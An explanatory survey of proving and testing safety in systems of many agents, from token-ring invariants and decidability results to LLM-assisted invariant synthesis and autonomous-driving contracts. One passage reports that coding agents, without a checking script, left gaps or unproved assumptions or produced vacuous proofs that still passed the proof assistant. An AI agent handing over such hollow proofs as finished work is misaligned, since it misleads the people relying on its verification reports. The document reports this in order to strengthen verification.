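The safety property, that at most one agent is critical, is true in every run but is not an inductive invariant. Suppose agent 1 is critical without holding the token, while agent 2 is waiting and holds it. The property is true here, but agent 2 can now enter, which makes two critical agents. This configuration never occurs in a real run, but a proof by induction on steps can assume only the proposed invariant, and the safety property does not mention the token. A configuration that satisfies a proposed invariant but can lead in one step to one that violates it is called a counterexample to induction.

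We can exclude this counterexample with a stronger condition that has two parts: exactly one agent holds the token, and every critical agent holds it. Both parts are true at the start. Together they imply the safety property, because two critical agents would both have to hold the token. Each kind of step also preserves them:

| Step | Exactly one agent holds the token | Every critical agent holds the token |
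|---|---|---|
| Request | The token stays where it is | No agent becomes critical |
| Enter | The token stays where it is | The agent that becomes critical holds the token |
| Leave | The token stays where it is | One agent stops being critical |
| Pass | One agent loses the token and another gains it | The agent that loses the token is not critical |

Neither part is enough alone. If we require only that exactly one agent holds the token, agent 1 can still be critical without it. If we require only that critical agents hold a token, there may be two tokens and two critical agents. The proof does not depend on n. It does not depend on the ring either, so it also works if the holder may pass the token to any other agent.

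### Checking a proposed invariant

*Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants* (Padon, Immerman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes checking a proposed invariant from finding one. Checking can be decidable even when safety is undecidable, because it involves only single steps rather than runs of any length.

Whether a computer can always complete the check depends on the logic in which we write the invariant. The ring needs only statements about all agents, which begin with ∀ ("for all"):

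- Safety property: ∀x, y: critical(x) ∧ critical(y) → x = y
- At most one token: ∀x, y: token(x) ∧ token(y) → x = y
- Critical agents hold the token: ∀x: critical(x) → token(x)

The safety proof does not need the fact that at least one token exists.

To check the invariant, a program searches for a counterexample to induction. A passing step involves two agents, the giver and the receiver, and a violation of the formulas above involves at most two more. If a counterexample had 1,000 agents, we could delete the 996 that play no part in it and still have a counterexample, because a statement about all agents remains true when some are removed. So the program only needs to search configurations of up to four agents. Deleting agents breaks the ring, so the program must let the holder pass the token to any agent, which includes every step the ring allows.

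The same reasoning works for any invariant in effectively propositional logic, a restricted form of first-order logic for which solvers can always complete the check. It mainly restricts statements such as "for every agent there is another agent that follows it", which can force a solver to consider ever larger configurations. Ivy, a verification tool based on this logic, displays counterexamples to induction as diagrams, and the user decides how to strengthen the invariant. Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich (2026) report in *Systematization of Knowledge* that researchers have used Ivy to prove the safety of the Stellar Consensus Protocol and a simplified version of HotStuff. Both protocols let the computers in a blockchain network agree on the blockchain's contents.

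### Why finding an invariant is harder

Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all configurations it can reach. But to use an invariant in a proof, someone has to express it in a language a tool can handle, and this may be impossible. For example, the token ring has no inductive invariant in a language that can describe only which agents are outside, waiting or critical. Such an invariant would have to allow all agents to be outside with any number of tokens in any positions. With two tokens, two agents could then become critical.

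Padon and colleagues proved that finding an invariant can be undecidable even where checking one is decidable. For any counter machine, they construct a system that is safe whether or not the machine halts, but that has an inductive invariant in the given language exactly when the machine halts. If it halts after k steps, the number of quantifiers the invariant needs is proportional to k. An algorithm that could always determine whether such an invariant exists would therefore solve the halting problem. The problem is undecidable even for invariants that use only "for all", if the system has at least one unrestricted relation between pairs of agents, such as "x has voted for y".

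If checking is decidable, the existence of an invariant is still semi-decidable, because a program can try every formula in order of length.

Padon and colleagues also found languages for which the search always ends. They order configurations so that one is below another if it satisfies every formula in the language that the other satisfies. If this ordering is a well-quasi-order, a backward search like the one for broadcast protocols either finds an invariant or shows that the language contains none. A system with no invariant in the language may still be safe, but knowing that none exists can help its designer. Padon and colleagues observed that systems researchers were willing to change their programs when a tool clearly showed why there was no invariant in the language.

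### Configurations as words

Regular model checking is a method for agents in a line or ring. It represents a configuration as a word with one letter for each agent. For the token ring, we can use o, w and c for agents that are outside, waiting or critical without the token, and O, W and C for the same states with the token. If agent 1 starts with the token, the starting configurations are O, Oo, Ooo and so on. The following pattern describes the invariant for every size:

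(o | w)\* (O | W | C) (o | w)\*

The bar means "or", and the star means "any number of times, including none". The pattern therefore requires exactly one agent with the token and allows no other agent to be critical. A transducer, which is a finite automaton that reads two words side by side, can recognise the permitted steps. From these, a program can compute the set of words reachable in one step from words that fit the pattern, and check that they all fit it too.

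A program that looks for the pattern by computing which configurations are reachable after one step, two steps and so on never finishes, even though the pattern is short. After k steps the token has moved at most k places, so large enough rings always have new positions for it to reach. Tools therefore need some way to find all the reachable configurations without computing them one step at a time.

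Esparza and Krasotin (2025) note in *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* that the reachable configurations have no such pattern in most models of distributed computing, including Petri nets and broadcast protocols. Safety is also undecidable in general for this method, because a word can represent the tape of a Turing machine.

A recent form of the method computes a set of "potentially reachable" configurations, which includes every configuration the system can reach and possibly others. The user chooses the kind of approximation, and the program computes the best one of that kind. If the set contains no unsafe configuration, the design is safe at every size. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that configuration. Deciding whether the set contains an unsafe configuration is EXPSPACE-complete.

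Esparza and Krasotin extended this approach to liveness and to systems that use randomness. One problem they study is whether anonymous agents that meet in pairs will, with probability 1, return to a given set of configurations infinitely often. The exact problem is Ackermann-complete, while the approximate version is EXPSPACE-complete. The approximation therefore has much lower worst-case complexity, but its answers are sometimes inconclusive.

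### Trap invariants

Another method uses very simple invariants called traps. A trap assigns a set of local states to each agent and requires that at least one agent always be in its set. *Abduction of trap invariants in parameterized systems* (Esparza, Raskin and Welzel, 2021) illustrates traps with a simplified version of a mutual exclusion algorithm by Edsger Dijkstra. To become critical, an agent raises a flag and inspects the others one by one. If it finds another raised flag, it lowers its own and starts again; otherwise, it becomes critical.

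In this algorithm, at least one of the following is true for any two agents:

- One of them has its flag down.
- One of them has not yet inspected the other.
- One of them is about to start or restart its inspection.

Two critical agents would violate this condition, since both would have their flags up and would have finished inspecting. To see why the condition stays true, suppose agent 3 inspects agent 5 and moves on, which it can do only if agent 5's flag is down. If agent 5 then raises its flag, it still has to inspect agent 3. It will find agent 3's flag up, unless agent 3 has lowered it.

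The condition involves only two agents, so the number of other agents does not matter. The method uses this in three stages. It finds traps that prove safety for one small system, generalises them to systems of every size, and checks whether the generalised traps prove safety for all sizes. If they don't, it continues with a size they do not cover.

The final check is decidable if each agent has a fixed number of local states. In Dijkstra's algorithm, however, an agent has to remember which agent it will inspect next, so its number of local states grows with the number of agents. Esparza and colleagues showed that the check is then undecidable. They used automatic theorem provers, which could still complete the check for several standard mutual exclusion algorithms.

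Traps can also be too weak to prove safety, as in a token ring with three or more agents. A trap that excludes a configuration with two critical agents must also exclude every configuration that can lead to it, including those in which two tokens circulate. Across these configurations, each agent takes every local state it can have in a correct ring. The trap therefore can't contain any of those states, so it excludes the starting configuration too. The token ring needs an invariant that limits the number of tokens.

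### Generalising from small systems

Many other tools also start from small systems. A model checker might show that, in a system of three agents, agents 1 and 2 never both hold the token. Since the agents are interchangeable, a tool can propose the same condition for any two agents in a system of any size. It must then check the proposal, because some conditions are true only in small systems. For example, "at most three agents are waiting" is always true with three agents but can be false with four.

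*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares several such tools. IC3PO generalises by symmetry, as in the token example, and works less well when the invariant depends on arithmetic or on the order of the agents. SWISS tries all candidates of a given form, which takes too long if the invariant is complicated. Endive combines conditions from a list that an expert must prepare for each protocol, so it can fail if the list lacks a necessary condition.

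### Large proofs by people

Before these tools could handle large protocols, researchers proved several real systems correct by writing the invariants themselves. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) verified the code of two complete systems. One runs identical copies of a service on several servers, and the other is a key-value store, a database that stores a value under each name. Developing the method and both systems took 3.7 person-years.

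Hawblitzel and colleagues divided each proof into three layers, which they illustrate with a simple lock that computers pass to one another. The top layer is the specification, a list of which computer held the lock in each round. The middle layer is a protocol in which the computers send messages, and the bottom layer is the code that runs on each computer. The proof shows that every run of the code corresponds to a run of the protocol, and that every run of the protocol corresponds to one the specification allows. They also proved liveness properties, for example, that a client who keeps repeating a request eventually gets a reply.

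In *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, Woos, Wilcox and colleagues used their proof framework, Verdi, to verify an implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a service consistent when servers crash or messages get lost. The proof has about 50,000 lines and needed 90 invariants, many of which depend on one another. For example, a proof about carrying out clients' commands also needs facts about leader elections, because a new leader must know every command that the servers have already accepted. When Woos and colleagues changed their plan during the proof of their first invariant, they had to update nearly every line. The finished proof covers safety but not liveness.

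Bondarev and colleagues surveyed more than 20 verified protocols and found that proofs of this kind usually cover any number of servers, and that proofs of liveness are much less common than proofs of safety. Formally verifying the global properties of these systems is therefore feasible, but it took so much human effort that few projects could undertake it.

### Invariants from language models

Early language models did little to reduce this effort. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt to prove 579 theorems from Verdi with GPT-3.5 produced 520 errors.

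Cao and colleagues obtained much better results by combining a newer language model with a search method called IC3. Their tool, IC3Syn, looks for a configuration that satisfies the conditions found so far but can violate safety in one step. It then searches backwards for configurations that lead to it. If the search reaches a starting configuration, the protocol is unsafe. If the search finds no earlier configuration, the tool asks the language model for conditions that would exclude the bad configuration. Model checkers test each suggestion on a small system, and the tool keeps only those that pass.

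This division of labour matters because a model often gets most, but not all, of an invariant right. One test used two-phase commit, a protocol that makes several computers either all commit a change or all abandon it. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 44 complete invariants before time ran out, and none was correct. Many included the condition that the coordinator sends an abort signal only if not everyone has voted yes. This is false, because a computer can vote yes and then crash. Each proposal contained 13 to 26 conditions, and the failed checks did not show which one was wrong. With IC3Syn, the same model had to exclude only a few bad configurations at a time, and the tool found an invariant in 171 seconds with two calls to the model.

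Cao and colleagues compared the methods on 29 protocols, with a limit of two hours for the two hardest and ten minutes for the rest:

| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 of 29 |
| IC3PO | 26 of 29 |
| Endive | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 of 29 |
| SWISS | 17 of 29 |

IC3PO was often faster on the protocols it could solve, so the language model's main advantage was on hard cases. IC3Syn checks invariants only on small systems. Cao and colleagues therefore used a separate proof checker to confirm that all 29 invariants are inductive for systems of any size. AI agents wrote most of these proofs.

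The hardest protocol lets MongoDB, a widely used database, change its set of servers while it is running. IC3Syn took about 75 minutes to find the invariant. Agents then wrote most of a proof of more than 3,000 lines, and people wrote none of it directly. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) reports a human proof for a related MongoDB protocol. That proof has 3,189 lines, including the protocol and the invariant, and took about four months of work, plus one or two months to find the invariant. The protocols are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in human effort is large.

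### Agents that write both the system and the proof

In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues gave agents only a specification and had them write both the code and the proof. They used seven specifications for distributed key-value stores, one of which requires that clients always see the effects of their own earlier writes. The agents succeeded on all seven, taking an average of 6.9 hours and $106 for each. Without the new method, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code each succeeded on only two. An earlier proof for a key-value store had taken an expert 9 to 12 months.

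The method develops the code and proof together. After each change, a proof assistant checks the unfinished proof, with the missing parts marked as gaps. An agent can therefore discover that a design does not work before writing the rest of the program.

A script also checks each finished proof for gaps, unproved assumptions and trivial results. With this script, 20 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof, compared with only 7 without it. In 9 of the other runs without the script, the agents left gaps or assumptions, and in the remaining 5 the proof was vacuous, meaning it established nothing useful. Passing a proof assistant's check is therefore not enough if an agent can choose what it proves.

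In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) went further and had agents design a new protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent across distant locations. On workloads that included writes, it was faster on average than the existing protocols they tested. Design, implementation and proof took about 24 hours and cost an estimated $199. The safety model and proof have about 98,000 lines, and producing them accounted for 91% of the text that the language model processed. The agents could use a library of definitions and proofs for earlier protocols, and notes that human experts had checked.

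While building this library, the agents also found four previously unreported flaws in published protocols. Two let different servers carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders. The new protocol had inherited a third flaw from an older design, and the researchers removed it before the final evaluation.

AI systems can now also write many proofs about ordinary programs, though their success varies. The prover in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) settled 597 of 600 problems in one benchmark. On a harder set of 2,000 statements about Rust programs, it proved 52.7% within 30 minutes each. Better provers can make verification easier, but any sound proof system will still leave some safe families without a proof.

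### What the proofs leave open

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the right statement. One of the flaws that Burgelin and colleagues report depends on this decision. In the implementation of a protocol called Bodega, a client that gets no reply in time repeats its request under a new number. Suppose a client sets a value to 1 but the reply is late. Another client reads the 1 and changes it to 2. The first client then repeats its request, which sets the value back to 1. The servers have behaved correctly if the specification treats the repetition as a new request, but if it treats both attempts as one write, they have wrongly carried it out twice.

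A proof about a protocol also does not cover the code that implements it. *Agora* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that found 15 previously unknown safety bugs in tests on implementations of four consensus protocols. The survey by Bondarev and colleagues lists earlier safety proofs for three of these protocols, Raft, HotStuff and BullShark. Burgelin and colleagues proved the safety of a model of their protocol and had a human expert compare the model with the code. Hawblitzel and colleagues verified the code itself, but they still had to trust the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

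The proof also depends on assumptions about the environment. The token ring proof treats passing the token as a single step, so it assumes that the network never duplicates a message. If agent 2 passes the token to agent 3 and then receives a second copy of the message that gave it the token, both agents hold a token and the invariant is false.

Hawblitzel and colleagues assume that the network may delay, lose or duplicate messages, but not alter them or falsify the sender's address. In their lock example, a number goes up by one each time a computer passes the lock on. In the token ring, an agent could use such a number to ignore any token that is not newer than the last one it received. The numbers can grow without limit, so the agents are no longer finite-state processes, but an inductive invariant can still cover them.

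Liveness requires stronger assumptions about the environment than safety does. Bondarev and colleagues cite Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one agent may crash. Liveness proofs for such protocols therefore usually assume that the network eventually delivers messages on time.

These assumptions are fairly easy to state for servers in a data centre. For vehicles, an invariant must also describe positions, speeds and braking distances, and the proof needs assumptions about the road and the people on it. One way to build such an invariant is to combine contracts, each of which guarantees that a vehicle behaves in a certain way as long as its surroundings behave as assumed.

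## Can rules for each agent guarantee the safety of the whole?

Designers can use assume-guarantee contracts to restrict what each agent may do from the start, so that safety follows for any number of agents. They then don't have to find a proof for a finished system. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) applies this approach to road traffic. A year later, Sifakis and Harel concluded that verifying global properties of autonomous systems is not feasible.

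### Allotting space to each vehicle

In this design, vehicles follow routes on a map of roads and junctions, and a central coordinator works in short cycles. At the start of each cycle, the coordinator assigns each vehicle a stretch of the route ahead, called its free space. The vehicle then chooses how fast to drive, moves, and reports its new position and speed.

Let v be a vehicle's speed, f the length of its free space, and B(v) the distance it needs to stop from speed v. Let δ be the distance it travels during the cycle. A prime marks a new value, so v′ is the speed at the end of the cycle. The contracts are then:

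| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | It can stop within its space: B(v) ≤ f | It can still stop within that space after moving: δ + B(v′) ≤ f |
| Coordinator | No vehicle has left its space, and the unused parts do not overlap | Every vehicle keeps at least its unused part (f′ ≥ f − δ), and no two new spaces overlap |

Two spaces also count as overlapping if both extend into the same junction. Vehicles never reverse or leave their routes.

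### Why the contracts prevent collisions

The inductive invariant has two parts: every vehicle can stop within its space, and no two spaces overlap. If both are true at the start of a cycle, they are true at the end:

1. Every vehicle can stop within its space, so the assumption in its contract is true. It therefore travels some distance δ and ends the cycle with δ + B(v′) ≤ f.
2. A braking distance is never negative, so δ ≤ f and the vehicle has stayed inside its space. No two spaces overlap, so no vehicles have collided.
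3. The unused parts of the spaces cannot overlap either. The coordinator's assumption is therefore true, and it allots new spaces that do not overlap.
4. Each new space is at least as long as the unused part of the old one, so B(v′) ≤ f − δ ≤ f′. Every vehicle can stop within its new space.

The vehicles and the coordinator rely on each other, but the argument is not circular because each component relies only on what the others have already done.

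The proof works for any number of vehicles because each vehicle's contract refers only to its own speed and space. A new vehicle can join if the coordinator has an unoccupied stretch long enough for the vehicle to stop in. The proof also allows positions and speeds to take infinitely many values.

Bozga and Sifakis note that free spaces can also be two-dimensional regions, which would allow overtaking. The same reasoning would work for drones that can hover, with volumes of air in place of regions. Fixed-wing aircraft would need a different contract, since they can't stop in the air.

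### Two cars on one road

In Bozga and Sifakis's sample values, a cycle lasts one second, and a car can accelerate at 2.5 m/s², hold its speed or brake at 3.4 m/s². Its braking distance from speed v is B(v) = v²/(2 × 3.4). In each cycle, the car takes the fastest of these options that satisfies its contract.

Suppose one car is 50 m behind another, which is 40 m from a stop sign. The rear car's space ends at the front car's current position, and the front car's space ends at the sign. The model treats cars as points, so a real system would have to subtract their lengths.

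| Time | Car | Position | Speed | Braking distance | Free space | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Rear | 0 m | 15 m/s | 33.1 m | 50 m | Hold |
| 0 s | Front | 50 m | 10 m/s | 14.7 m | 40 m | Accelerate |
| 1 s | Rear | 15 m | 15 m/s | 33.1 m | 46.25 m | Brake |
| 1 s | Front | 61.25 m | 12.5 m/s | 23.0 m | 28.75 m | Brake |
| 2 s | Rear | 28.3 m | 11.6 m/s | 19.8 m | 43.75 m | Accelerate |
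| 2 s | Front | 72.05 m | 9.1 m/s | 12.2 m | 17.95 m | Brake |

At the start, the rear car cannot accelerate, because it would travel 16.25 m and then need another 45.0 m to stop, and it has only 50 m. It can hold its speed, because it would travel 15 m and then need 33.1 m to stop, for a total of 48.1 m. A second later it has only 46.25 m, so it has to brake.

Braking always satisfies the contract, because each metre travelled while braking reduces the remaining braking distance by a metre. For example, when the rear car brakes from 15 m/s, it travels 13.3 m in one second and then needs another 19.8 m to stop, which adds up to its initial braking distance of 33.1 m.

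The rear car can stop in time even if the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, because the rear car's space never extends past the front car's current position.

### From traffic rules to free spaces

The coordinator must also decide which vehicle gets the space at a junction. Bozga and Sifakis write traffic rules as formulas that limit a vehicle's speed under certain conditions, then translate these into limits on its free space. For example, "be able to stop before the sign" becomes "the free space ends at the sign". If several limits apply, the coordinator uses the nearest one.

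At an all-way stop, the vehicle that has waited longest goes first. If two have waited equally long, the one at the entry with the higher fixed priority goes first, which prevents the four-way-stop deadlock.

Bozga and Sifakis proved that a coordinator following their rules for safe distances, all-way stops, merging and speed limits satisfies its contract. The proof for traffic lights needs further assumptions about how the lights work. The roads must also suit the speed limits. At the sample braking rate, a road with a 50 km/h limit that leads to a junction must be at least 28.4 m long, so that a car entering it at that speed can stop before the junction.

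### Driving without a coordinator

Real traffic has no central coordinator. In the design of *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, also by Bozga and Sifakis, each car works out its own free space from what it can see. The design reduces driving to three kinds of situation:

- On an open road, the car follows whatever is ahead.
- When merging, the car joins a road or lane where other vehicles have priority. Overtaking consists of two merges.
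- When crossing, the car passes through a junction with traffic lights, a yield sign or stop signs.

The car needs to consider only the nearest vehicle ahead and at most one approaching vehicle on each road that meets its route. If it can stop behind the nearest vehicle ahead, those further on don't matter. It can also ignore vehicles behind the nearest approaching one, because they are responsible for stopping behind it. If the car sees no vehicle, it assumes that one is just out of sight. If that unseen vehicle would be on a side road, the car also assumes it is approaching at the speed limit.

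Merging and crossing each have two phases. In the caution phase, the car drives so that it can stop before the junction or merging point. In the progress phase, it goes ahead and follows the next vehicle. At a yield sign, it may switch to the progress phase only if

V × t + B(V) ≤ d

where V is the speed limit on the main road, t is the time the car needs to get through, and d is the distance of the approaching vehicle. The approaching vehicle then still has room to brake after the car has got through. With a limit of 50 km/h and a time of 4 seconds, it must be at least 84 m away.

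This condition replaces the coordinator. A car's free space never extends further than B(V), the distance it needs to brake from the speed limit. If a merging car has met the condition, the approaching car is further than B(V) from the merging point, so its free space ends before that point and the two spaces cannot overlap. The rest of the proof shows that one cycle preserves safety, both while a car stays in one situation and when it moves to another. So if all cars start in a safe state, they never collide, however many there are and whatever routes they take.

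The design controls speed and leaves steering to another part of the software. It does not yet cover U-turns or parking.

### Safety and progress

The safety contracts allow traffic to stand still forever. A coordinator satisfies its contract even if it never allots new space, because every vehicle keeps the space it has. All the vehicles eventually stop without colliding.

Bozga and Sifakis therefore add two requirements. A vehicle must move if its space has at least a certain length. If all vehicles have stopped, the coordinator must give at least one of them that much space. Together, these requirements ensure that traffic never stops permanently.

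The traffic rules alone do not meet the second requirement. Vehicles in a full roundabout can block one another while others wait to enter. To prevent this, the coordinator can limit how many vehicles are on each loop of roads. For example, a loop might have four junctions joined by four 50 m roads, with each stopped vehicle taking up 10 m. One vehicle can block each junction and five can fill each road, so it takes 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 vehicles to block the loop. With fewer than 24, at least one vehicle can always move.

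This guarantees only that some vehicle moves. A car at a yield sign can still wait forever if the main road is always busy. Without a coordinator, a car can get stuck even at an empty junction. If a hedge limits the car's view of the main road to 60 m, the car must assume that a vehicle is approaching at 50 km/h from the edge of its view. If the car needs at least 4 seconds to get through, it never has the required 84 m gap.

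Large gaps between cars also reduce how much traffic a road can carry. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) presents a less cautious rule for learned driving software. The rule subtracts the front car's braking distance from the gap the rear car needs, on the assumption that the front car cannot stop instantly.

Suppose two cars drive at 15 m/s and brake equally well. The allotted-space rule requires a gap of 48.1 m for the rear car to hold its speed. With a one-second delay before braking, the less cautious rule requires only 15 m. If cars are 5 m long, a lane can carry about 1,000 of them an hour under the first rule and 2,700 under the second. But a gap of 15 m is not enough if the front car hits something and stops instantly.

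### What the guarantees assume

Both proofs assume that the vehicles or the coordinator know the relevant positions and speeds, that the map is correct, and that B(v) is long enough. The design without a coordinator needs several more assumptions about roads and visibility.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The car detects everything relevant | A camera misses a motorcyclist |
| The map is correct | Roadworks have moved a stop line |
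| The car can stop within B(v) | Ice halves the braking rate, so the rear car in the example needs 66.2 m but has only 50 m |
| The visible stretch of road does not shrink | A lorry pulls up and hides the main road |
| Ordinary road separates junctions and merging points | A slip road ends right at a roundabout |
| Speed limits do not rise on the approach to a junction | A 30 km/h zone ends just before a crossing |

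The cycles must also be short. If the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h and cars brake at 3.4 m/s², a cycle may last at most about 0.2 seconds.

A designer can allow for some of these failures, for example by using the braking distance for icy roads all year. The theorem still holds, but the cars drive more slowly or keep larger gaps. Such a margin doesn't help if a car fails to detect an obstacle at all.

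### One vehicle that breaks the rules

Neither theorem applies if even one vehicle breaks the rules. In the design with a coordinator, part of the proof still holds. As long as the coordinator keeps the compliant vehicles' spaces apart, each compliant vehicle stays inside its own space, so compliant vehicles do not hit one another. The first collision must therefore involve the vehicle that broke the rules. But if that vehicle pushes a compliant one out of its space, the compliant one may then hit others.

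Suppose there is no coordinator, and a car is driving at 15 m/s with a clear road ahead when another pulls out of a side road and stops 20 m in front of it. The first car has followed every rule, but it needs 33.1 m to stop, so even if it brakes at once, it hits the other car at about 34 km/h.

A stricter design could require cars to slow down wherever another car might pull out, but to be able to stop within 5 m, a car could drive no faster than 21 km/h. Compliant cars can therefore protect themselves against rule-breakers only by driving much more slowly.

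The theorems can still help investigators after a collision, though too late to protect the people in the cars. A collision means that at least one component broke its contract or some other assumption was false, so investigators know what to look for.

Other vehicles also cause many of the crashes in simulations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 192 accidents generated by a tool called AV-Fuzzer, in which the simulated vehicles around the car under test were responsible for 151 of the accidents.

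### Does existing driving software follow the rules?

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) based a test method on the division into a few driving situations. The tests put a car in situations where it must choose between caution and progress, and revealed major defects in the driving software of Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL.

Li and colleagues extended the comparison to four systems that each use a single AI model for the whole driving task. In their tests, the approaching vehicle drives at the speed limit and the vehicle ahead stands still. They calculate the smallest distances at which the car can get through safely, then test the systems at distances close to these. Other vehicles obey the rules, and the car always has a safe option, even if it is only to wait.

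All eight systems sometimes went ahead when they should have waited. At intersections with yield signs, seven of them made this mistake in 47.5% to 71.5% of test cases. These failures included breaches of priority rules as well as collisions. Five systems also failed some cases that were easier than ones they had passed.

Some systems were too cautious. Apollo waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of the tests on merging at a yield sign. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), MILE never changed lanes, even when its route required it and no other vehicle was present. Another system tested there, InterFuser, appeared to do well in the traffic-light tests, but it was driving through red lights.

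The theorems apply only to vehicles that satisfy their contracts, so these results do not contradict them. But the results show that a designer cannot assume that existing driving software complies. The tests covered open systems in simulation, so they do not show how commercial robotaxis would perform.

Both proofs depend on the braking function B(v), which assumes that a car's braking distance depends only on its speed. Li and colleagues found that this was not true of seven of the eight systems. Apollo, for example, needed 26 m more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 m/s than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30 m/s.

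Suppose such a car is driving at 30 m/s with just enough space to stop. If its software replans the braking once the car has slowed to 27.5 m/s, the car may need 26 m more than it has left. It would then break its contract even though it began braking in time. Designers can avoid this by having the software calculate each change of speed from the current state alone, as a car that brakes at a constant rate does.

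## What can testing and runtime monitoring establish instead?

Testing and runtime monitoring examine particular runs, so they don't require an argument that covers every number of agents. Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to validate a whole autonomous system. They also describe a trend towards handling hard-to-predict hazards by checking a system while it operates and intervening when something goes wrong.

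### Choosing what to simulate

Sifakis and Harel propose a test architecture with three parts: a simulator, a scenario generator and a monitor. The simulator contains a map and a model of how each agent behaves. In each cycle, it gives every agent the relevant information about its surroundings, then computes the next configuration from the agents' actions. The scenario generator steers the simulation, for example by setting where vehicles start and which routes they take. The monitor checks each run against the specification, and the generator can use the results to select the next scenario.

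Sifakis and Harel reject the idea that a low enough risk per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety, because some miles reveal much more than others. Simulating a million miles on an empty motorway does not test how vehicles behave at the four-way stop, but a generator can produce the deadlock there in a few steps by placing a vehicle on each of the four roads.

They therefore want testers to explain how simulated miles relate to real ones. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million hours of real traffic, and a car fails in one in a thousand such situations. Random simulation would need about a billion hours to reveal the fault, but a generator that starts every test in the dangerous situation would need only about a thousand tests. To turn the results into a failure rate for real traffic, testers would have to know how often the situation arises. They would also need reason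 to believe they had not overlooked other dangerous situations.

Sifakis and Harel also suggest grouping scenarios that satisfy the same properties and testing only one from each group. For example, two configurations in which three vehicles follow one another in a lane could count as equivalent if the vehicles' positions and speeds are similar enough in both. This could save many tests, but someone would first have to show that the grouped scenarios are equivalent.

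### How many hours without a failure?

If a system fails with probability p in each hour, independently of other hours, it gets through N hours without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of a failure by then would have been more than 95%. Sifakis gives typical failure rates for three kinds of system, and the formula shows how much testing each would take.

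| System | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-effort system | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| Rocket | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| Aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 |

A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would collect three billion hours of driving in 34 years. But adding up hours across cars works only for failures that affect cars independently. Gridlock is a failure of the whole fleet, so an hour of driving by all 10,000 cars provides only one hour of evidence about it.

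The system must also stay the same. Sifakis noted in 2018 that Tesla was updating its cars' software every month. 10,000 cars driving non-stop for a month would collect 7.3 million hours, which gives a bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. After an update, those hours count only if someone can show that the new software is no more likely to fail.

### From 100 agents to 1,000

The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) raises the question of whether a property proved for n robots also holds with one robot more or fewer. The same question applies to tests, since results with 10 or 100 agents cannot establish with certainty how 1,000 will behave. Sometimes there is a known cutoff, a size up to which checking every system is enough to prove the property for all larger ones. But that check must be exhaustive, and tests cover only some of the possible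 runs.

The robotaxi company Waymo ran into a problem of scale in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages, and the problem arose despite Waymo's experience of more than 100 million driverless miles.

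A simple model shows how such a fault can stay hidden. Suppose each car drives for ten minutes between requests, and staff can answer 60 requests a minute. The staff can then keep up with as many as 600 cars, and 100 cars make only 10 requests a minute. With 1,000 cars, about 600 are driving at any moment and the other 400 are waiting, each for nearly seven minutes. Tests with 10 and 100 cars would show almost no delay. An engineer who knows the staff's capacity can predict the backlog from the model, but not from those tests.

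### Statistical checks of swarms

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a property is to hold by running a model with random events many times. *AS2FM* (2025) applies it to complete models of robot control systems, and *The SCAN Statistical Model Checker* (2026) presents a tool, still in development, for large models with many concurrent parts. By a standard formula, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many agents the model contains.

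*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) also finds that the number of runs does not depend on the number of robots. It scores how well the robots meet their specification and looks for a minimum score that they reach in at least 97.25% of runs, with 99.9999% confidence. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) uses the calculation behind 3/N, but with this stricter confidence level. Showing that the violation probability is at most 2.75% then takes 496 runs.

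In all 100 trials of the barrier-based method with simulated teams of three and four robots, the violation probability estimated from another 1,000 runs was below the calculated bound. But the runs with four robots had to be twice as long. Each bound also applies only to the team size that the researchers simulated, so a larger team needs its own runs, though it may not need more of them than a smaller team.

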